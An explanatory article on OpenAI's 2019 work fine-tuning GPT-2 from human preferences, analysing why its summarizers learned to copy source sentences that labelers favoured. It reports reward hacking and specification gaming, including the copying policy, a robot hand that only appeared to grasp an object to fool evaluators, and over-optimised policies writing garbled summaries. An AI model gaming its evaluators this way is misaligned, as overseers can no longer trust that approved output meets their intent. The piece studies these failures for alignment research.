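# How OpenAI's GPT-2 summarizers learned to copy sentences to please human labelers (2019)

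## How were the summarizers trained, and what were the labelers asked to do?

In September 2019, a team at OpenAI trained the company's language model GPT-2 to write summaries that paid human labelers would choose, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. The labelers preferred these copied sentences even to summaries written by people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) suspected that some labelers had been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

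A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token according to these probabilities. GPT-2 learned to do this from a large collection of web pages. If a user adds "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article, GPT-2 will produce text that resembles a summary but may not be true or useful.

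Developers had two established ways to do better. In supervised training, the model imitates summaries that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that received higher rewards. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, possibly millions of them, so researchers had mostly computed the reward with a formula. For summaries, the usual formula was ROUGE, or Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it as a set of measures counting the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with an ideal summary written by a human. The human-written summary that comes with each text in a dataset is called its reference summary.

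ROUGE is a measurable proxy for what the designers want, and it can rise while the summaries get worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found this with news articles in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. After supervised training, their model scored 38.30 on ROUGE-1, the variant that counts single words. Reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone raised the score to 41.16, but human raters found those summaries the least readable. Ziegler and colleagues cited this work as a reason to base the reward on human judgments instead. They were also motivated by safety, and argued in the OpenAI post that accompanied their paper, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that a reward learned from people could include criteria such as "don't lie".

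### Learning from comparisons

The training method came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two video clips of a program's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give higher scores to the clips people preferred. The program, called the policy, then trained against the reward model's scores, and people only occasionally had to make new comparisons. The paper likens the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving them absolute scores. The procedure is now called reinforcement learning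 from human feedback (RLHF). *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (ICLR Blogposts), a study of the code OpenAI released with the 2019 paper, cites ChatGPT as the best-known product of RLHF.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour to make. It adds that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips by hand, and the result was less elegant.

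A failure from that year in the game Pong bears on the summarizers. When the team gathered all its comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the team concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

The other failure came from the human evaluators. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model could have been accurate here, since the evaluators did approve of what they saw, and more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the trick. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues,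 2020) lists the robot as an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose.

### Four summaries and one choice

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, starting with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. GPT-2 wrote four candidate summaries of each text, and the system sent the text and all four summaries to Scale AI, a data-labeling company, where a paid labeler picked the best one. Showing four candidates instead of two made better use of the labeler's time, since reading the text was a large part of the work.

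In an earlier version, labelers gave ratings from 1 to 10. OpenAI dropped these ratings because good labelers used the scale differently from one another and scores drifted as the policy's output changed. Also, when most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could pass the quality filter with a simple strategy.

The reward model was a separate copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that turned the network's internal state into a single number. It read the text and one summary together and gave its score at the last token. Write x for the text, y₀ to y₃ for the four summaries, b for the one the labeler chose, and r(x, y) for the score. The reward model's predicted probability of the labeler's choice is a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Training adjusts r to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the labels:

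$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

Suppose the four scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the first summary has a predicted chance of 7.39/10.39, or 71%, and each of the others just under 10%. If the labeler does choose the first, the loss is 0.34. If the labeler chooses one of the others it is 2.34, and training shifts the scores accordingly. (Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. Taken literally, that version would train the reward model to give the chosen summary the lowest score. The corresponding formula in Christiano and colleagues has the sign.)

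This kind of label records which summary the labeler chose, but not why. If a labeler who weighed every sentence and one who glanced for familiar wording chose the same summary, their labels would be identical, and the reward model would learn from both.

### Training the policy

The policy started as another copy of GPT-2 and was trained with PPO for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one text and one summary. PPO, an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes higher-scoring outputs more likely while removing the incentive to change the policy too much in a single update. The largest runs used 60,000 labels. Because 5% of the queries went to five labelers each, those labels covered roughly 50,000 distinct sets of four summaries, or about 200,000 summaries in total. The reward model scored 2 million summaries without human input.

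The policy did not train on the raw score. The authors subtracted a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives the summary, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The authors fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If the current policy is 100 times as likely as the original GPT-2 to produce a summary, the deduction is 0.46 for a news article and 0.14 for a Reddit post. For scale, the authors normalized the reward model so that its scores on the original GPT-2's summaries had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

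The penalty kept the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores meant something. When the authors removed it in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the output collapsed into repeated words and exclamation marks. But it constrained the policy less than one might suppose. For a given β, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

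The optimal policy multiplies each summary's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one summary scores 0.2 higher than another, a fifth of a standard deviation, its relative probability rises about sevenfold at β = 0.1 and nearly 800-fold at β = 0.03. A small but consistent advantage in score could therefore make a habit that GPT-2 showed only occasionally dominate its output. Actual training does not fully reach this optimum. On the sentiment test, where the researchers could estimate the optimum, a significant gap remained after 2 million episodes.

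In offline data collection, labelers see only the original model's outputs. The main summarizers instead used online collection, in which labelers judge the current policy's summaries throughout training, for the reason discussed earlier with Pong. The system trained the reward model once before the first episode and retrained it 19 times during policy training, each time starting from the original GPT-2 and using every label collected so far. It requested labels faster at first, so halfway through the episodes it had requested three quarters of those due after the initial set. Policy training paused if labels ran short.

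### The texts and the models

OpenAI used two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with the highlights that the sites published with them. The version that Paulus and colleagues used has 287,113 articles for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries that the posters added. Ziegler and colleagues cut each text to 500 tokens, ending at a line break so that labelers would see whole sentences, and let the policy write up to 75 tokens. During training, a summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens received a fixed score of −1.

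Extractive summarizers copy passages from the text, while abstractive ones summarize it in new words. GPT-2's design and the training loop allowed the policy to do either, and the authors added no special mechanism for copying.

The main copying model, the 60k model, is GPT-2 after online RLHF on 60,000 labels. It trained on the articles and posts but never used the reference summaries, so whatever RLHF taught it about good summaries came by way of the labelers. The authors compared it with several others:

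- the zero-shot model, which is GPT-2 with the "TL;DR:" prompt and no further training;
- the supervised model, which is GPT-2 after training to imitate the reference summaries;
- a combined model, which had the supervised training first and RLHF on 60,000 labels afterwards;
- lead-3, a baseline that simply copies the first three sentences of the text.

They also trained online models on 15,000 and 30,000 labels, and one offline model on 60,000.

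### What OpenAI told the labelers

Ziegler and colleagues print the labelers' instructions in an appendix. Labelers were told to read the text and select the best summary. A summary was good if it was useful and good overall, stated the important points accurately, and made sense on its own. It was bad if it included information absent from the text or, for news articles, quotations that did not appear verbatim in the article.

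OpenAI did not ask labelers to prefer new wording or to penalize copied sentences. It also gave them no rule for the common case in which every candidate summary had some defect. For example, one summary might be complete but wrong on a detail, while another was correct but left out the main event. OpenAI's researchers found it hard to make such choices consistently themselves.

Besides written instructions, the researchers gave labelers about 100 example comparisons with the researchers' own answers. These examples may explain why the paper says labelers were told to penalize redundancy, even though the printed instructions don't mention it. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying post that "we'd only asked them to ensure accuracy", but the instructions also asked labelers to consider usefulness and coverage of the important points.

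The difference matters for how much the instructions encouraged copying. A copied sentence meets the accuracy conditions almost automatically, because it adds no information and any quotation in it is verbatim. But it can still miss the point of the article or start with "he" before the person has been introduced, and the instructions gave labelers grounds to reject it for either problem.

### Quality control

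Scale AI checked the labelers with benchmark questions. To create these, it taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, had them judge many of the original GPT-2's outputs, and kept the items on which several of them agreed. Freelancers did the main labeling. Scale mixed benchmark questions with the live ones and removed freelancers who did badly on the benchmarks.

At the start of training, freelancers couldn't tell the test questions from the rest, because the original GPT-2 had written the summaries in both. As training changed the model, its summaries stopped resembling those in the test questions. Freelancers could then in principle spot the test questions, so a good result on them became weaker evidence of how well someone was judging the new summaries.

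Online collection made this harder. Scale typically had about 30 minutes between receiving a set of summaries and returning the label, so it had to rework its usual quality systems. By the time it identified a poor worker, OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on some of that worker's choices, and OpenAI often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. The labels for the offline experiments were no cleaner, because OpenAI had collected them under the same time pressure. OpenAI came to favor batched collection, which gathers labels in large rounds between training runs and leaves time to check them.

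The authors also checked the quality of the labels afterward. Two of them labeled 100 sampled queries that five labelers had each answered, all with summaries from the original GPT-2. On the Reddit posts, the two authors picked the same summary 61% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. Two labelers agreed 46% of the time, and an author and a labeler 38%. (The main text of the paper gives 46% as the rate between authors and labelers, but the appendix attributes it to pairs of labelers.) The labelers seem to have agreed with one another more than with the authors, but the 38% figure has a margin of five points, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

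## What did the summarizers learn to do, and how were they rated?

Ziegler and colleagues print summaries of a few randomly chosen texts in the appendix to their paper. One text is a news article about the launch of Project Fi, a Google phone service that used both Wi-Fi and cellular networks. The reference summary includes the names of the service and the two companies whose networks carried it, the price of $20 a month, and the refunds for unused data.

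The zero-shot model also gave the name and the price, but it called the price "introductory", while the article gives it as the price of basic service. The supervised model announced the launch twice and ended on a fragment of a longer sentence. The 60k model skipped the article's opening line and copied the next two sentences in full, beginning with "Google is already the world's most popular phone software provider". Its summary was true to the article but omitted the service's name and price. The combined model also copied two sentences, one of which included the name.

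### How much the models copied

To measure copying, OpenAI calculated the share of sentences in each set of summaries that did not appear in the source text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

| Source of the summaries | New sentences, Reddit posts (TL;DR) | New sentences, news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Zero-shot model | 96.3% | 91.7% |
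| Supervised model | 96.9% | 83.6% |
| Combined model | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| 60k model | 29.0% | 2.5% |

The 60k model therefore copied 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, while the combined model copied 6% and 30%. These figures miss some near-copies, because a sentence with one changed word counts as new. On a Reddit post about the musician Emma Blackery, for instance, the 60k model copied four sentences in a row but dropped the word "complicated" from one.

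These rates are high even compared with that of a system designed to copy. The summarizer in *Get To The Point* (2017) had a built-in mechanism for copying words from a news article, and it reproduced whole sentences 35% of the time. The 60k model had no such mechanism and copied nearly three times as often on news. The counting methods may differ slightly, since *Get To The Point* gives a copying rate of 1.3% for reference summaries and OpenAI's figures imply 3.3%.

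Before RLHF, the zero-shot GPT-2 model copied 3.7% of its sentences when summarizing Reddit posts and 8.3% when summarizing news articles. RLHF made it copy most of its sentences. RLHF affected the supervised model much less, roughly doubling its copying from 3.1% to 6% on posts and from 16.4% to 30% on articles. The two models started with almost the same copying rate on posts, so the starting rate can't explain why RLHF raised the zero-shot model's rate to 71% and the supervised model's only to 6%.

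### "Smart copiers"

Ziegler and colleagues described their models as "smart copiers" because the models varied which sentences they copied. To study this, the researchers counted how often a summary began with the same three words as the text. The 60k model's summaries did so for 28.3% of 30,000 Reddit posts and 77.6% of 13,368 news articles.

The authors then picked out texts whose opening words would make a poor start to a summary. These were 3,762 posts that began with a word such as "hi", "hey" or "so", and 297 articles with a colon among the first three words, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". The 60k model copied the openings of only 0.2% of the posts and 1.4% of the articles.

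The authors cautioned against concluding that the reward model had learned to tell useful sentences from filler, because the zero-shot model, which was not trained with a reward model, also skipped preambles. It copied the opening words of 10.4% of all the articles but only 1.0% of those with a preamble. On 297 articles, the difference between 1.4% and 1.0% is one article. On the posts, the zero-shot model's rate fell from 1.3% to zero.

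A reward model that simply gave higher scores to copied sentences could have produced the same pattern. RLHF starts from the probabilities that GPT-2 already gives to different summaries, and GPT-2 rarely began a summary with a greeting. With such a reward model, training would mostly have increased copying from the places where GPT-2 already tended to copy. The preamble test can't distinguish this from a reward model that recognized which sentences mattered.

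### What the labelers preferred

To compare two sources of summaries, the researchers drew 1,024 texts from the test set and took one summary of each text from each source. Three labelers saw the two summaries in random order and picked the better one, following the same instructions as in training. The majority decided the winner for each text. The table gives the percentage of texts that each source won.

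| Comparison | Reddit posts (TL;DR) | News articles (CNN/Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|
| 60k model vs. zero-shot model | 96–4 | 91–9 |
| 60k model vs. supervised model | 97–3 | 80–20 |
| 60k model vs. combined model | 80–20 | 74–26 |
| 60k model vs. reference summaries | 96–4 | 84–16 |
| 60k model vs. lead-3 | 45–55 | 40–60 |
| Lead-3 vs. reference summaries | 97–3 | 89–11 |
| Lead-3 vs. combined model | 75–25 | 85–15 |

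By this measure the 60k model wrote much better summaries than people did. OpenAI's researchers found that result worrying and disagreed with the labelers, writing in their post that the reference summaries were accurate and better captured the overall message. At least on Reddit, though, the labelers were right to reject some references. The one for the Blackery post reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

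After 60,000 labels and 2 million episodes of training, the 60k model also lost on both datasets to lead-3, which always takes the first three sentences. This is less surprising on news, because reporters tend to put the main facts first. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found that the output of existing news summarizers overlapped more with the first three sentences of each article than with the reference summaries. Reddit posts have no such convention and often open with a greeting or some background, but labelers still preferred lead-3 to the 60k model on 55% of the posts.

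These verdicts are a problematic measure of quality because the 60k model was trained on the choices of Scale's labelers, who then judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous". A high win rate shows that the model learned the labelers' preferences, including any bad habits, but not that those preferences were good. The lead-3 results are more informative on this point because lead-3 involves no training and could not have adapted to the labelers, yet they still preferred its copied text to the references.

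The published figures for lead-3 against the references are identical to those for lead-3 against the supervised model on both datasets, which affects that evidence. This may be a coincidence, or the authors may have entered one row twice by mistake.

Later work supports the direction of the news result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), more carefully trained labelers rated news summaries from 1 to 7, giving lead-3 an average of 6.23 and the references 5.54. But they rated simple copying baselines poorly on Reddit posts, so the 97–3 result there has no such support.

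Length could also have influenced the labelers, because a longer summary can include more of the important points. In the 2020 ratings, lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer than the references, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68, only slightly above the references' score. The 2019 paper reports no such adjustment. The 60k model's summary of the Blackery post has 54 words, while the reference has seven. Some of the 60k model's advantage over the references may have come from length, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate how much.

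### ROUGE scores and accuracy

The authors also scored the summaries with ROUGE, averaging three of its variants. They checked accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the text supported every statement in it.

| Model | ROUGE average, TL;DR | ROUGE average, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate summaries, TL;DR | Accurate summaries, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
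| Zero-shot model | 10.57 | 20.63 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| 60k model | 11.23 | 28.73 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 11.88 | 31.08 | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Combined model | 12.48 | 31.60 | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Lead-3 | 11.75 | 31.55 | – | – |

On both datasets, ROUGE ranks the combined model first and the 60k model below the supervised model, although labelers preferred the 60k model to both by wide margins. This is partly because ROUGE measures resemblance to the reference summaries, which the 60k model had never used. The supervised model also learned from the full training set, which is much larger than 60,000 examples. If the labelers were right to reject the references, a low ROUGE score is little reason to think a summary is bad.

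Accuracy gave the labelers at least one good reason to prefer the 60k model to its more abstractive rivals. A reader who wanted varied, newly written summaries would choose the combined model over the 60k model, but in the accuracy check, nearly two thirds of the combined model's summaries of Reddit posts contained something the text did not support. Ziegler and colleagues describe the usual errors as swapped names and invalid mixtures of several sentences. The supervised model's summary of the Blackery post is an example of the second kind: "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why." The post's writer was jealous of her ability and had no clue why her music was so moving.

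With only 30 texts per dataset, the check can distinguish a count of 26 from one of 8, but not 11 from 8. The authors round the 60k model's accuracy to 90% and 95% in the text, but the counts come to 87% and 97%. They did not include the reference summaries in the check, so no figures support their statement that the references were accurate. They were generally uneasy about publishing their own judgments of their models, and this is the only such result they reported.

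The definition of accuracy also leaves out what a summary omits. In one of the printed samples, a Reddit user praises the early seasons of a television series and then complains at length that the last season ruined it. The 60k model copied only lines from the first part. Each of them is faithful to the post, but together they read as a recommendation. (The supervised model did worse, with "10/10 would watch again".)

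A copied sentence can even become false out of context. In another sampled post, the writer argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong with some vote counts, and gives a made-up example introduced by "E.g." The 60k model copied the example without the "E.g.", so an imaginary machine tally of 120 votes reads like a reported fact.

### How reliable are the comparisons?

Training on more labels did not consistently improve the results. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the 15,000-label model by 79% to 21% but lost to the 30,000-label model by 40% to 60%. On news articles, it beat the 30,000-label model by 62% to 38% but lost slightly to the 15,000-label model, by 47% to 53%. More labels should not make a model worse, and Ziegler and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise.

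Differences between training runs are a more likely source of that noise than the choice of texts. With 1,024 texts, the choice of texts gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to be the main source, since a 60–40 result is more than six standard errors from an even split. But two runs with identical settings can produce quite different models, and the authors could not afford to repeat many runs with human labelers. Another run might therefore have narrowed or reversed the gaps between the 60k model and lead-3, which were 10 points on Reddit posts and 20 on news articles. The wins of 80% or more over the references and the supervised model are much less likely to depend on a single training run. The same is true of the jump in copying, which the authors saw consistently after RLHF.

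The same problem affects the comparison between online and offline data collection. The authors say in the introduction that labelers preferred the online model on Reddit posts 71% of the time, but their results table gives 64%, and they do not explain the difference. For news, the table gives 65%. The online model also scored about three points higher on ROUGE for news articles, though the authors warn that this gap could be largely noise. When they read the summaries themselves, they found that the offline model was often inaccurate.

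The team had an easier time with two style tasks, in which GPT-2 continued short passages of fiction in either a positive or a vividly descriptive way. For these tasks, 5,000 labels were enough. Labelers preferred the trained models to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 labels did barely better than those trained on 5,000, and online collection brought no clear benefit over offline. The authors suggest that GPT-2 may have needed so few labels because language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples. The labelers' job was also simpler, because they could judge whether a sentence or two of fiction sounded happy without checking every claim against an article.

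## Was copying the easiest way to be accurate, or did it exploit a labeler shortcut?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. OpenAI told labelers to penalize errors but not copying, and when the original GPT-2 happened to copy a sentence, the result was accurate. Labelers who read carefully would have chosen many copied sentences because they were accurate, and training would then have made copying more common. Ziegler and colleagues concede that such a model has "degenerated to copying", but say it at least does not lie.

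The other explanation is that labelers took a shortcut. Checking that a sentence appears in the article is much quicker than deciding whether a new sentence describes the article fairly, so a labeler in a hurry could pick whatever was copied. OpenAI described this rule in its post as "if the summary copies, then select it."

The researchers inferred the shortcut from their results. They do not report watching labelers work, timing their answers or asking them how they chose. In the paper's abstract, they wrote that the models "may be exploiting" simple heuristics, but in the post they stated as fact that labelers want to work as quickly as possible.

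Both explanations could be partly true, since a labeler might use copying as a quick test of accuracy. The difference shows when a labeler compares a copied summary with an accurate one written in new words. A labeler who uses the shortcut will choose the copied summary, even though checking accuracy would give no reason to prefer it.

### How much accuracy can explain

The 60k model really was more accurate than the models it beat. A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose labelers always chose an accurate summary over an inaccurate one, and chose at random when both or neither were accurate. Let a be the share of the 60k model's summaries that were accurate and p the share for its rival. If their errors are independent, the 60k model should win this share of the texts:

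$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - p)$$

Against the combined model, the rule predicts that the 60k model would win on 75% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. It actually won on 80% and 74%. Across all six comparisons with the zero-shot, supervised and combined models, the rule accounts for more than half of the 60k model's lead over an even split. These estimates are loose because the accuracy counts come from only 30 texts per dataset, but accuracy clearly explains some of the lead.

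The rule fails for the reference summaries. If the references were all accurate, as the authors believed, the 60k model should have won 43% of the posts and 48% of the articles. It won 96% and 84%. Accuracy alone would explain the result on articles only if about 29% of the references were accurate. On the posts, the 60k model would win only 93% under the rule even if every reference contained an error. So the labelers were also using some other standard.

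That standard was not simply copying, though. On news, both lead-3 and the 60k model copied nearly everything, so a labeler who looked only for copying would have had no basis for choosing between them. Lead-3 still won 60% of the articles. On posts, where 29% of the 60k model's sentences were new, the same labeler should have favored lead-3 by a wide margin, but it won only 55%. (Some of those new sentences were near-copies that a hurried labeler might have taken for copies.)

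### Did the labelers share a habit?

If labelers shared a shortcut, they should agree with one another more often than with the authors. They seem to have done so on the Reddit posts, where they agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the authors 38%. On the sentiment task, which had no article to copy from, they agreed with one another 38% of the time and with the authors 44%, roughly as expected if they were trying to do the same thing as the authors but made more random mistakes.

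This evidence is weak, both because of the margin of error and because the paper's main text and appendix differ on whom the 46% describes. They differ in the same way on the sentiment task. If the main text is right, there is no evidence here of a shared habit.

This check also gave the labelers few chances to show a preference for copied sentences, because all the summaries came from the original GPT-2, which copied fewer than 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts. If the four summaries in a query had 12 sentences in total, at most 44% of the queries would have included a copied sentence. The labelers may well have shared some other preference, such as one for more detail.

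### The news references were often poor

Stiennon and colleagues returned to the question in 2020. Their labelers, who were paid by the hour, also rated lead-3 above the news references. To check that this was not a mistake, the researchers examined a sample of the judgments and read the labelers' explanations.

Labelers rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference in 20 of 143 cases, and rated the reference higher by a similar margin in seven. Of the references in those 20 cases, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 added information not in it. Excluding the 20 cases would have improved the references' relative score by about half a point, most of the 0.69-point gap.

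The likely cause is that the news sites wrote these highlights to appear next to the headline, which the dataset does not include. For example, one Daily Mail article is about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary mentions the robots' old car parts and CCTV-camera heads, but not the company or the event. It received an overall score of 3, while the article's first three sentences received a 7.

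Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers had judged these cases reasonably, and that treating the highlights as reference summaries may be a problem. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) adds that researchers had largely ignored the quality of the summaries because the summaries were useful for training.

This undercuts the 2019 paper's defense of the references. Six of the eight people who wrote that paper also worked on the 2020 paper that made this correction. But failures this severe affected only 14% of the sample, while the 2019 labelers preferred lead-3 to the reference on 89% of articles, so bad references explain only some of that result.

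Some people may also like copied text in news summaries. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model that copied much more. Overall, the annotators liked the two equally and rated the more abstractive summaries as more informative only 51.1% of the time. One annotator, who had written abstractive summaries for the same project, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. This result comes from one person, and the annotators agreed very little on overall preference, but it suggests that people may not judge summaries by the style they write in themselves.

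### The shortcut is more plausible on Reddit

On Reddit posts, the 2020 labelers gave simple copying low scores. In one post, a woman complains that her boyfriend is neglecting his doctoral studies and their relationship for a video game. A baseline that copied the post's opening produced only a greeting and a statement that the couple had been happily dating for a year. The labeler gave this summary 7 out of 7 for accuracy but 1 for coverage and 2 overall, whereas someone who only checked for copying would have found nothing wrong with it.

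The 2019 labelers, by contrast, preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of posts. This is the best evidence for the shortcut, but the two groups of labelers judged different material. The 2019 references included jokes and fragments, like the seven-word one about Emma Blackery. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens and removed those with certain levels of profanity or openings such as "Edit" or "P.S.". These filters cut the dataset by 57%, from 287,790 posts to 123,169.

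Even if 57% of the references in the 2019 test were also unfit, and the labelers were right to reject all of them, they would still have rejected at least 93% of the others. Jokes and fragments alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Length is harder to rule out as a reason labelers preferred copied text to the reference summaries. OpenAI ended both the models' summaries and lead-3 between the 55th and 75th tokens, so the copied text was generally longer than even the longest references that passed the 2020 filter. The published figures don't separate the effect of length from that of a shortcut in this comparison. Length can't explain why the 60k model beat the supervised model on 97% of posts, because OpenAI cut both models' summaries to the same range.

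### Does copying predict what labelers choose?

A more direct test would measure how often labelers' individual choices favored the more heavily copied summary when accuracy and length were similar. OpenAI released some of its 2019 labels, and the Hugging Face user vwxyzjn hosts a copy in *lm-human-preferences*, with folders for both summarization datasets. No one appears to have published this test on them. The reproduction in ICLR Blogposts focused on the style tasks.

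The closest test uses the 2020 labels. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's sequence of word pairs also appeared, in the same order, in the source. They then compared pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often people chose the one that copied more, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

| Summaries compared | Who chose | Chose the more copied summary |
|---|---|---|
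| Reddit, smaller supervised model | Researchers | 62% |
| Reddit, smaller supervised model | Labelers | 58% |
| Reddit, larger supervised model | Labelers | 56% |
| Reddit, larger RLHF model | Labelers | 53% |
| News, larger supervised model | Labelers | 50% |

The researchers favored copying at least as much as the labelers did, although their figure has a margin of four points. Careful judges could therefore slightly prefer copied text on Reddit, perhaps because models make fewer mistakes when they copy. But OpenAI supervised these labelers much more closely than the 2019 freelancers, and the models in the test copied far less than the 60k model, so the 2019 labelers may still have used a shortcut.

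Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, analyzed 5,000 of the same Reddit comparisons. They tagged each summary, partly with GPT-4, for traits such as its length or invented facts. They then ranked the traits with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a method for ranking players from their match results. Heavy use of long copied passages ranked tenth among the most favored traits, with an estimated strength of 0.0316, and minimal use of them was among the least favored, at 0.0161. In this model, a trait's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so heavy use has a 66% chance of beating minimal use.

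The method counts a win for every trait of the winning summary. If labelers chose a summary because it was accurate or thorough, and it also had long copied passages, copying got some of the credit. Serving the same purpose as the original post ranked first and the absence of invented facts ranked seventh, both higher than copying.

Better records of how labelers worked would help show whether they were taking a shortcut. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, recommend monitoring response times to identify labelers who do not read the texts thoroughly. They also suggest practice questions that include merely extractive summaries, with feedback after each question. Response times from 2019 could have shown whether labelers who often chose copied text were also unusually fast.

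### How a mild preference became near-total copying

Neither explanation requires labelers to have chosen copied text nearly every time. The formula for the best possible policy under the KL penalty shows why. Suppose every summary is either copied or new, and the reward model scores copied ones higher by Δr on average quality being equal. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of copying by a fixed factor:

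$$\frac{P_{\text{opt}}(\text{copied})}{P_{\text{opt}}(\text{new})} = \frac{P_{\text{GPT-2}}(\text{copied})}{P_{\text{GPT-2}}(\text{new})}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

The table uses the paper's values of β and starts from the original GPT-2's copying rates. The values of Δr are assumptions, since the paper does not report how much higher the reward model scored copied text.

| Assumed advantage in score (Δr) | Copying on news, β = 0.1 | Copying on Reddit, β = 0.03 |
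|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 1.0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the scores are on the scale used in the reward model's loss, an advantage of 0.5 means a labeler choosing between one copied and one new summary would pick the copied one about 62% of the time. This conversion is only approximate because OpenAI rescaled the scores afterward. A preference that mild would be hard to notice in individual labels, but it could still lead to a policy that copies 93% of the time.

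This is only an illustration, because the starting rates count sentences rather than whole summaries and training stops short of the optimum. The results don't follow the formula closely. The weaker penalty on Reddit should have allowed more copying, but the 60k model copied less on Reddit posts than on news, perhaps because copying had a smaller score advantage there. The formula also doesn't explain why the combined model copied so little on posts. Its labelers may have seen too few copied sentences for the reward model to learn much about them, but Ziegler and colleagues did not test this.

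### Where did the process go wrong?

The researchers wanted accurate summaries that conveyed the overall message. They wrote instructions for this, and labelers used them to choose among summaries. The reward model learned to predict those choices, and the policy learned to raise the reward model's score. The last two steps largely worked, since labelers preferred the 60k model to the original GPT-2 on more than 90% of texts.

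The problem began with the instructions and the labels. The benchmark questions also gave Scale AI few chances to spot a labeler who favored copied text, because they used summaries from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied. The authors acknowledged that they "failed to detect and penalize this behavior". Their own aim was not entirely clear either, since two of them often disagreed about the best summary.

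The same project also had a coding error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in a sentiment run. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the error trained the model to write such text fluently. Correcting the signs would fix that error, but the copying arose with the code working as intended.

Whether the copying counts as reward hacking depends on how broadly the term is defined. Krakovna and colleagues define it broadly, but a narrower definition would require the policy to exploit a mistake in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues produced a clear case of this in 2020 by training policies too hard against an early reward model. The predicted preference for the summaries kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell. One resulting summary, of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly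 postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

Labelers could have corrected that reward model by rejecting such summaries. The 2019 labelers approved of the copied sentences, so more labels from them would have reinforced the copying, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The broad sense of reward hacking fits reasonably well on Reddit, where copying often missed the point of a post, but less well on news, where the opening sentences were sometimes better than the reference summaries.

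## Did OpenAI fix the problem, and do models still exploit human judges?

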